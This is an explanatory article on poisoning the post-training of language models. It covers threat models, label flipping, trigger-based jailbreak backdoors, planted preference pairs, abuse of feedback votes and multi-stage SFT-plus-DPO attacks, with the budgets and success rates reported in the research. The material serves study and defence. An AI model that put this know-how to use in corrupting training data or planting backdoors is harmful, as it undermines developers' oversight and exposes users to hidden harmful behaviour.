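# Poisoning the post-training of language models: who controls the data, the rewards and the completions in reinforcement learning

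## How post-training works and what a threat model must state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it follows instructions unreliably and has little tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers use post-training to make it follow instructions more reliably and refuse such requests. Post-training covers all training after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

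Much of the post-training material comes from outside the company that trains the model. Contractors write and rank answers, users type the prompts, other research groups publish datasets, and other companies' models write or grade some of the text. Any of these suppliers could poison the model, which means corrupting its training material so that it learns something the company did not intend. How much a supplier can change the model's behavior depends on where the material enters training and what the training algorithm does with it.

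### Demonstrations, preference labels and PPO

OpenAI set out the classic post-training sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The sequence starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and adjusts the model's weights to make every token of those answers more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, some from users of its API and some from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors also wrote the answers, so a supplier at this stage writes the text that the model learns to imitate.

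Next comes the reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score. It learns from preference labels, each of which is a judgement that one of two answers to a prompt is better. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of that size breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs. Training fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ is the answer the labeller preferred to $y^-$, then

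$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training moves the scores so that the labels on file become more probable. A false label moves them too, in the wrong direction. What enters at this stage is one choice per pair, and the people or models that judge the answers supply it.

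The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ for the model as SFT left it, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$$

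The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The reward model learned from answers written by the SFT model or a similar model, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers. Without the penalty, PPO can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

The reinforcement learning step adds only new prompts. OpenAI had 31,000, all from its users, and kept at most 200 per user account, which also limits how much any one user can insert. But the scores still depend on the labels from the previous step, so a contractor who falsified labels influences the reinforcement learning without taking part in it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

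### DPO, and who supplies the data now

Training a reward model and then running PPO against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both and train the model on the preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The best possible model under the PPO objective determines the reward function that produced it, up to a term that cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

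$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Each ratio compares the probability the model now gives an answer with the probability it gave after SFT. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the ratios in favour of the preferred answer. The update gives more weight to pairs where the model's current ranking contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues report that models can degenerate without this weighting.

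This weighting is sensible for honest labels, but it gives false labels too much influence. A model that has learned the honest ranking from the rest of the data will rank a falsely labelled pair the opposite way from its label, and the formula then gives that pair more weight than the honestly labelled ones. The same suppliers matter as for a reward model, but here their labels train the final model directly, without a separate reward model in between.

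The suppliers have changed a lot since 2022. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its whole recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), and the recipe relies little on hired labellers. The SFT data for the smaller of its two reasoning models has about 2.27 million examples. About 83,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning and many of the answers. For DPO, a strong model wrote the preferred answer to each prompt and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one, so the labels record which model wrote each answer and don't come from anyone comparing them.

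The institute added another kind of label for a version of the model that does not write out long reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 open models. A corrupt contractor has little opportunity to tamper with a pipeline like this, but the maker of the judging model could, and so could anyone whose chats end up in a public collection.

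### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so the developer needs no judge. The Allen Institute for AI named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). The program, called the verifier, replaces the reward model and typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the institute's later recipe, the mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, and the code verifier runs a set of tests.

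The institute trained Tülu 3 with PPO, which needs yet another network, of about the same size as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already found a way to do without it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) it introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several completions for the same prompt and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. A completion is the full text that the model generates, including its written reasoning. If completion $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

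$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If one completion in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The right completion's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong one's is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4}$, or about 0.433. Dividing each difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the right completion and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

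With two correct completions out of four, the advantages would be 1 for the correct ones and −1 for the others. If all four are correct, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A correct completion therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others in its group are correct. The effect grows with group size. DeepSeek sampled 64 completions per question, and a lone correct answer among 64 has an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$, about 7.9. The Allen Institute for AI leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the weight of questions that are very easy or very hard. Its version would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in a group of four with one correct completion. The institute also drops the KL penalty, which DeepSeek had kept.

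The feature of GRPO that matters most for poisoning is that $A_i$ has no index for position in the text, so the same number applies to every token of the completion, from the opening words of the reasoning to the final answer. Suppose the right completion in the example is 200 tokens long and contains an irrelevant sentence halfway through. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, the irrelevant sentence gets the same 1.73 as the arithmetic. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) identify this as the root of the weakness they exploit. DeepSeek also tried a variant that scores each step of the reasoning, so the number differs between steps, but Blagoev and colleagues object that even these scores do not judge every word.

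GRPO and RLVR are separate inventions, though people often treat them as one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) finds that most current RLVR systems use GRPO, but DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments scored completions with a trained reward model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data because no outside labels enter it. That is right for GRPO with a verifier, but if a reward model scores the completions, GRPO passes on whatever that model learned from its own training data. The Allen Institute for AI still uses a language model as the judge for open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer.

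Without the labels, an attacker can still corrupt other material. RLVR needs prompts, reference answers or test cases, and a checking program. The institute trained its smaller reasoning model on roughly 105,000 prompts from 13 datasets, many of them made by other groups. The developer's own machines normally generate the completions, but in decentralised training other people's machines generate some of them.

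### The five questions

DeepSeek's researchers put all of these methods into one formula. Each training step takes some text and raises or lowers its probability by an amount that a coefficient sets. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In DPO its sign comes from the preference label, and in GRPO the advantage largely determines it. An adversary can therefore go after the text or after the number that multiplies it, and these call for quite different kinds of access. A threat model is a statement of what access the adversary has. It should answer five questions:

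1. Which component does the adversary control? It might be the demonstrations, the labels, the prompts, the verifier, the completions or part of the model.
2. What can the adversary send? A labeller sends one choice per pair, and the author of a demonstration sends free text.
3. What does the adversary know about the data format, the reward, the training method and the model's weights?
4. What does the adversary want the finished model to do, and on which inputs?
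5. What is the budget? That is, how much may the adversary corrupt?

A good threat model also states what the adversary cannot do. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the adversary knows the format of the fine-tuning data and can add a small number of examples to it, but cannot alter the weights after training, interfere with deployment or choose the training settings. From this description, a reader can tell which defences would matter against this adversary.

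Attack budgets need care because researchers count them in different units. Sanderson and colleagues give theirs as a share of a dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fixes the number of examples that the attacker can change. The two measures diverge as the dataset grows, because a fixed share then covers more examples.

A percentage can also mislead when it is taken from only part of the training data. In the SFT experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, the poison ratio is a share of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, while the whole SFT set has 24,500. A ratio of 2% is therefore 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set.

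### Poisoning, backdoors and attacks on a finished model

Poisoning is a broader term than backdoor. A poisoned model may misbehave everywhere, as when Blagoev and colleagues teach models to put a set phrase into their answers to mathematics problems of any kind. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is often a phrase, but in *MetaBackdoor* it is the length of the input. Backdoors are harder to find because a developer who tests the model on ordinary prompts sees normal answers.

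*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into two phases, injection and activation. Injection happens during training and changes the weights. Activation happens later, when someone sends the finished model an input containing the trigger. That person need not be the one who injected the backdoor, and a user could activate it by accident if the trigger is a common enough word.

Attacks on a finished model have no injection phase. A jailbreak, for example, is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. It exploits existing weaknesses and leaves the weights unchanged. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) therefore distinguish an attacker who can only send prompts and read outputs from one who can influence instruction or preference data. They add that the word "poisoning" is too vague by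 itself, because an adversary may poison training data, a store of documents that the model consults, or the benchmark used to evaluate it.

Researchers measure success with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a trained model's outputs that show the behaviour the adversary wanted. Papers calculate it differently, so the same ASR in two papers may measure different things. Sanderson and colleagues put a trigger into harmful questions and count, by manual inspection, how often the model complies. Blagoev and colleagues use no trigger and count how many completions from honest participants' models contain the unwanted content. For an attack that aims at long-winded answers, they report the length of the completions as the ASR, although length is not a share.

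### A contractor with 1% of the labels

A hypothetical case shows why the five questions are useful. A developer has 100,000 preference pairs to label and gives 1,000 of them, picked at random, to a contractor who wants the finished model to recommend a certain company's products.

She controls some of the preference labels. For each pair, she can only choose between two answers to a prompt, and she writes neither the prompt nor the answers. She knows the labelling instructions and the pairs on her screen, but not whether the developer will use PPO or DPO, or which of her pairs a colleague will label again. She wants the model to recommend the company whenever a prompt names it, so the company's name is her trigger. The ASR is the share of answers that recommend the company when new prompts name it. Her budget is 1,000 labels, or 1% of the total. That is modest, since on a team of 40 contractors,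 the size of OpenAI's in 2022, each would supply 2.5% if they split the labels evenly.

Now suppose that the company comes up in 4% of the pairs, or 4,000. About 40 of those reach her. Even if she falsifies every one, honest colleagues will label the other 3,960. She would probably fail, because honest labels would outnumber hers 99 to 1 on the only prompts she cares about.

If she can also write prompts, she could put an odd phrase into each of her 1,000 prompts, and every pair in the dataset with that phrase would carry her label. Sanderson and colleagues give their adversary this power, letting it add the trigger to the prompts it selects and swap the preferred and rejected answers. The budget is 1% in both cases, but how much an adversary can do with it depends on the answer to the second question.

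The developer could try to detect her by checking how often she agrees with other labellers, but honest labellers often disagree. OpenAI's agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If she reversed all 1,000 labels, her agreement rate would drop to about 27% and the check would expose her. If she reversed only the 40 that mention the company, it would drop to about 71%. On 1,000 pairs, chance alone moves the rate by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so a drop of that size would not prove that she had tampered with the labels. The check also requires a second label on every pair she handled, which roughly doubles the cost of labelling those pairs.

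One person may also have access to more than one component. For example, OpenAI's contractors ranked answers and also wrote demonstrations and some of the prompts. The table lists the main points of entry.

| Component | What enters | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (SFT) | Prompts with answers to imitate | Contractors, dataset publishers, makers of the models that write the answers |
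| Preference labels (reward model, DPO) | A choice between two answers | Contractors, makers of the models that judge the answers |
| Reward model (PPO, sometimes GRPO) | A score for each completion | Anyone who supplied its labels, or an outside party that trained it |
| Training prompts (PPO, GRPO) | Questions for the model to answer | Users whose chats the developer collects, dataset publishers |
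| Verifier (RLVR) | Reference answers, test cases, checking code | Dataset publishers, makers of the models that write the tests |
| Completions (GRPO) | Full texts, including the reasoning | Outside participants, if training is decentralised |
| Model weights | A starting model, or updates to part of one | Publishers of the starting model, insiders, operators of machines that hold a part |

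## Annotators who corrupt preference labels

An annotator who wants to poison a model through its preference labels can label the worse of two answers as better. Under PPO, this false label can affect the language model only through the reward model. Experiments since 2023 have found that the reward model is easy to corrupt but that much of the damage may never reach the language model.

### From a false label to the model's behaviour

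Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one. On an honestly labelled pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and training raises $d$ with a gradient of size $1-\sigma(d)$. If the annotator flips the label, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-d)$, and training lowers $d$ with a gradient of size $\sigma(d)$. At $d=3$, where the reward model is confident and right, the gradient has size 0.05 for an honest label and 0.95 for a false one, so one false label offsets about 20 honest ones on such pairs.

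However, honest labels push $d$ up harder as it falls. If a share $p$ of the labels on similar pairs is false, $d$ settles where $\sigma(d)=1-p$. With 5% false labels, $d$ is about 2.9, and the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. An attacker who scatters false labels over ordinary pairs must falsify more than half of the labels on those pairs to reverse the ranking. She can avoid having to outnumber the honest labels by using a trigger that nobody else uses, because $p$ is then 100% on the pairs that contain it.

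The signal weakens during PPO, which trains on answers that the language model writes itself, not on those in the preference pairs. A high score for harmful answers has no effect unless the model sometimes writes one, and a model that has learned to refuse rarely does. The trigger must also appear among the PPO prompts, or the model never receives a reward for responding to it. The KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point.

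### A backdoor that fades in PPO

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured the damage at both steps. Their backdoor was meant to make a model comply with any harmful request containing a trigger. They used about 42,500 preference pairs on harmlessness published by the AI company Anthropic, and simulated the attack by adding the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping the labels on those pairs. In Anthropic's procedure, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, so this attacker has more power than one who only labels.

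The reward models were trained from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model made by Meta. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safe answer above the harmful one. All the prompts in these pairs contained the trigger. A share below 50% means that the harmful answer scored higher in most pairs.

| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
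|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row corresponds to 212 poisoned pairs. On pairs without the trigger, the reward models' accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% at every poisoning rate, so a developer who tested them only on such pairs would not have noticed the poisoning.

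Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO and tested the resulting models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, ten times the amount that had already reversed the reward model's preferences. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the prompts, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, but then the harmful behaviour spread little to other topics. All of these results depended on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in PPO.

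Where the backdoor survived, reinforcement learning with PPO made it generalize to new prompts and topics, whereas supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Annotators often cannot edit prompts, so *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can only flip labels but can choose which ones. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which take more compute to generate, and tries to leave its safety intact so that nobody notices the attack.

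The attacker first selects pairs in which the annotators preferred the shorter answer. Of these, the attacker keeps the pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scores almost equally, because flipping their labels does little harm to safety training, and then flips the labels of those with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's. When they instead flipped labels at random among pairs with a shorter preferred answer, 57% of answers were longer.

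The attack was less stealthy than hoped. It raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, though flipping labels at random raised it to 13.7%. When the trigger was a common question word, the attack also affected prompts without that word. Answers to those prompts grew from 62 to 71 tokens, and the share that were harmful rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. At a rate of 1%, choosing which labels to flip had no clear advantage over flipping them at random.

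The attacker in these experiments also reads the whole dataset, which an annotator with a small random batch cannot do. The attacker does not need a clean reward model, because an off-the-shelf moderation model also worked. As a defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. Answers shortened only to 77 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose further, to 12%.

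### Inserting whole preference pairs

Someone who contributes to a public dataset can add new pairs and write the answers in them. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, did this to make a model praise or criticise a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, without any trigger. They had another language model rewrite good answers to mention the entity in the desired tone. Some planted pairs ranked such an answer above one that the original annotators had rejected, and others ranked it above one that mentioned the entity in the opposite tone.

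Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to a dataset drawn from Reddit and 2,000 (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data. Before poisoning, reward models scored the planted answers above the annotators' favourites in 14% to 67% of cases, depending on the dataset and the tone. After poisoning, they did so in 80% to 95%. For the last step, the researchers used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The model writes 32 answers to a prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one the reward model scores highest.

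After three rounds, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of entity, tone and dataset. Success meant that the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers. In ten of the twelve cases with a positive tone, they appeared in at least 95%, but negative mentions were harder to produce.

The planted answers also went into supervised fine-tuning, so the model was trained to produce the wanted mentions before the reward model scored anything. These results therefore do not show that corrupting 1% of the labels is enough on its own. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably need an entity that the clean model already mentions in more than about 5% of its answers. The estimate is rough because it comes from runs with both stages poisoned, but it fits the account of PPO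 above, since a reward can only strengthen what the model already writes.

As a defence, the paper recommends getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned model's answers, it selected few that contained the planted mentions until most of the answers did.

### Why DPO is easier to poison

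DPO removes the obstacle that weakened the backdoor in PPO because it trains the model directly on the preference pairs. A false label therefore favours a harmful answer over the safe one even if the model would never have written the harmful answer itself.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on the same Anthropic data with the same kind of backdoor. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO was no easier to poison than PPO, and both needed about 4% to 5% of the pairs. DPO became easier to poison when the attacker selected the pairs. To do this, they trained a clean DPO model, ranked the pairs by how strongly it favoured the honest answer, then added the trigger to the highest-ranked pairs and flipped their labels. These pairs have a large $d$, where a false label has the most effect.

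GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, LLaMA-2 7B scored 3.42 when the poisoned pairs were 0.5% of the data (about 210 pairs) and carefully chosen, and 3.43 when they were 4% (about 1,700) and picked at random. With 0.5% picked at random, it scored only 2.26.

Rando and Tramèr tried the same trick with PPO, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap, and saw no consistent gain, even though a reward model has the same kind of loss. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate stages of learning protect it. That is plausible, since choosing more effective pairs to poison doesn't make the language model write more harmful answers for the reward model to score.

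A poisoning rate of 0.5% can be enough, but this depends on the length of training and the model. After two passes, the selected pairs scored 2.09 and random ones 1.99, hardly a difference. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for a single pass in most of their experiments, so part of the gap between 0.5% and 5% may come from longer training. On Mistral 7B, another open model, 0.5% had a modest effect and 1% a strong one. The attacker also needs a copy of the model to rank the pairs, and the rankings transfer poorly between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and for Google's Gemma overlapped by 22%, and LLaMA-2's list had almost nothing in common with either.

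All these figures are for attacks that put a trigger in the prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an annotator who can only flip labels would have to flip them in about 25% of the data, even when choosing the flips well, and they call that rate impractical. Developers can therefore remove most of the danger in this setting by preventing annotators from editing prompts.

Filtering the data afterwards worked less well. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods from image classification, which flag examples with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or high loss. None separated the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the deliberately chosen poisoned pairs but missed most of the randomly chosen ones.

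### What theory says about steering a model

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many preference pairs an attacker must add to turn a model into a particular target model. Their attacker knows the clean data, the starting model and the training method, and can construct two answers that differ in any way the attack requires. They model rewards as linear functions of fixed features, and the language model as log-linear, meaning that it turns linear scores of fixed features into probabilities, whereas a real network learns its features during training.

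For DPO with no honest data at all, the number of pairs is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta^\dagger$ are the parameters of the starting model and the target, $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker will accept, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the start. Doubling the distance to the target roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If the dataset already holds $\bar n$ honest pairs, the proven minimum falls by $\bar n$. For a large dataset and a nearby target, this minimum is below zero, so it guarantees no protection.

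Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. This seems to contradict the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, but the theory assumes that reinforcement learning always finds the best possible model for the corrupted reward. In practice, a model trained with PPO has to generate harmful answers before they can be rewarded, and its failure to do so probably protected it in the experiments.

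Work on flipping labels is more recent than work on adding pairs. The two gradient weights in the reward model's loss, $\sigma(d)$ and $1-\sigma(d)$, always add up to 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses the corresponding fact for a log-linear model trained with DPO: a flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, so an attacker can calculate the effect of each flip before training starts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a poisoned dataset and finds another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. Both results suggest that experiments with random flips overstate how many labels a skilled attacker needs to flip.

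### Is RLHF "inherently robust"?

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be "inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned annotations". They tested one goal on one dataset, with two sizes of one model family and mostly random poisoning. The answers in the dataset came from models other than the one being trained. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently if a developer collected preferences on the trained model's own answers.

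They suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already copes with annotators who disagree. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because tolerance for noisy labels should show up in the reward model, and the reward model was the part that failed at 0.5% poisoning. The later step, in which the model writes its own answers, better explains the robustness.

Later work has narrowed the claim more than refuted it. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack by Wu and colleagues that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels, but that attack targeted reward-model learning, which Rando and Tramèr had already found fragile. Wang and colleagues changed a PPO-trained model, but they corrupted 5% of the labels. The clearest exception is DPO, which also belongs to RLHF in the broad sense and can fail at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 1% if the attacker chooses the pairs and controls the trigger. "Inherently"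 is therefore too strong, since Rando and Tramèr measured the protection only for PPO. Their experiments also did not cover the multi-stage attacks in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* or the corrupt training platform in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025).

Defences against deliberate label flips are still new. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO for settings where an adversary can flip up to a fixed number of labels, and presents this setting as a gap in earlier research.

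### Poisoning through feedback buttons

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. A user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer, so an attacker must get the model to produce a false claim before she can reward it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, did this with prompts that ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. Ideally, the false statement appears about half the time, because the attacker can't upvote a claim the model never makes, and a model that always makes it has little left to learn. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, although the training experiments used only open models with 7 billion parameters.

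Hillel and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. When asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The attack was much weaker on open questions. When asked what the animal was, the model still gave its original answer even with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to instil, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overwrite its knowledge. Under DPO, they report rates of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions.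 They call these effects comparable to KTO's, although 11% is far below the 65% reported for KTO.

Adding honest feedback did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr had leaned towards the share, because two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. But a second pass only repeats the same prompts, and they never varied the size of the dataset. Judging by the loss, dilution may fail because votes about cooking or grammar do not offset votes for a false claim about the stock market. The attacker's share of the feedback on her chosen subject matters most, and on an obscure subject she may supply all of it.

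Limiting each user's contributions would help only partly. OpenAI's 2022 cap of 200 prompts per account would have let a single account supply all the poisoned data in the main experiments. Filtering out repeated prompts would not be enough either, because the attack worked at least as well when Hillel and colleagues mixed several wordings.

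## Adversaries at successive training stages

Most of the attackers described so far corrupt one dataset, and researchers measure the damage from that dataset alone. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on demonstrations and then trains it on preferences uses at least two datasets, often from different suppliers, and both could be corrupt. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues found that two such attacks can succeed together even when each fails alone.

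### The sequential threat model

The threat model has three adversaries. One poisons the SFT examples, another poisons the preference pairs for DPO, and a third poisons the pairs that train the reward model for PPO. A single attacker may fill several of these roles, or separate attackers may fill one each without knowing about each other. The developer's computers are trustworthy, so the adversaries can act only through the data.

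All three adversaries want the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase. The SFT adversary adds the trigger to harmful prompts and replaces the refusals with harmful answers. The other two poison preference pairs as Rando and Tramèr did, by adding the trigger to the prompts and swapping the labels. The developer again reuses the reward model's prompts in PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The SFT data mixed refusals with other examples, and the preference pairs came from the same Anthropic harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of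 two responses at each turn. A crowdworker could falsify a label simply by picking the safer response.

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the researchers gave each model 250 held-out harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and checked whether it complied. Nonsense counted as a failure. A bare promise to help counted as much as detailed instructions, so they also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

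### Poisoning SFT and DPO together

After SFT alone, models trained on 2% poisoned data complied with more than 90% of the triggered requests and almost none of the others. Clean DPO then reduced the ASR on Qwen3 1.7B to 0%, even when 4% of the SFT data was poisoned. The clean preference pairs do not contain the trigger, so ordinary refusal training removed the backdoor as a side effect.

The result changed when the preference pairs were poisoned too. Sanderson and colleagues state the budgets as percentages of datasets of very different sizes. The SFT percentage is based on only the 4,500 refusal examples, so 1% is 45 examples. Rando and Tramèr count about 42,500 pairs in the preference data, so 1% is about 425 pairs. The table converts the results for Qwen3 1.7B into approximate numbers of samples.

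| SFT poison | DPO poison | Sum of percentages | Poisoned samples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180 examples) | None | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638 pairs) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% (22 examples) | 1% (425 pairs) | 1.5% | 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (212 pairs) | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all on DPO. The split attack also needed 30% fewer samples, which strengthens this conclusion, and it reached a high ASR earlier in DPO training. If extra poison never hurts the attacker, 22 SFT examples replaced more than 200 preference pairs. However, the gap between 92.8% and 100% is only 18 answers out of 250, and repeating the training with a different random seed might change it.

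In their other comparison, the budget of 2% plus 0.5% reached an ASR of only 60.8%. They describe it as the greater total budget, but it contains about a third fewer samples than the budget that reached 100%. The lower ASR may simply come from halving the number of poisoned preference pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence about how an attacker should divide a fixed number of samples.

Poisoning the same number of samples takes more work in SFT data than in preference data. The attacker must write a complete harmful answer for each SFT example, but for a preference pair only needs to add a trigger and swap the preferred and rejected answers. An attacker with access to only one of the datasets cannot substitute samples in the other.

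The DPO formula suggests why a few SFT examples might help so much. DPO can widen the gap between the two answers by making the refusal less likely, without making a harmful answer likely, whereas an SFT example directly raises the probability of the harmful answer. Swapping the answers in the preference pairs may also teach the model little about what a harmful answer looks like, because neither answer contains dangerous instructions in the examples that Sanderson and colleagues print.

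A separate experiment shows that a model can learn to prefer an attacker's answer without reliably writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) started from clean SFT versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B and poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts Pythia produced the behaviour the attacker wanted 30% of the time and Qwen only 7%. The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while Sanderson and colleagues trained all the weights in DPO. The 92.8% from DPO poison alone therefore comes from one model and one training setup, and developers should not treat 1.5% as a general threshold.

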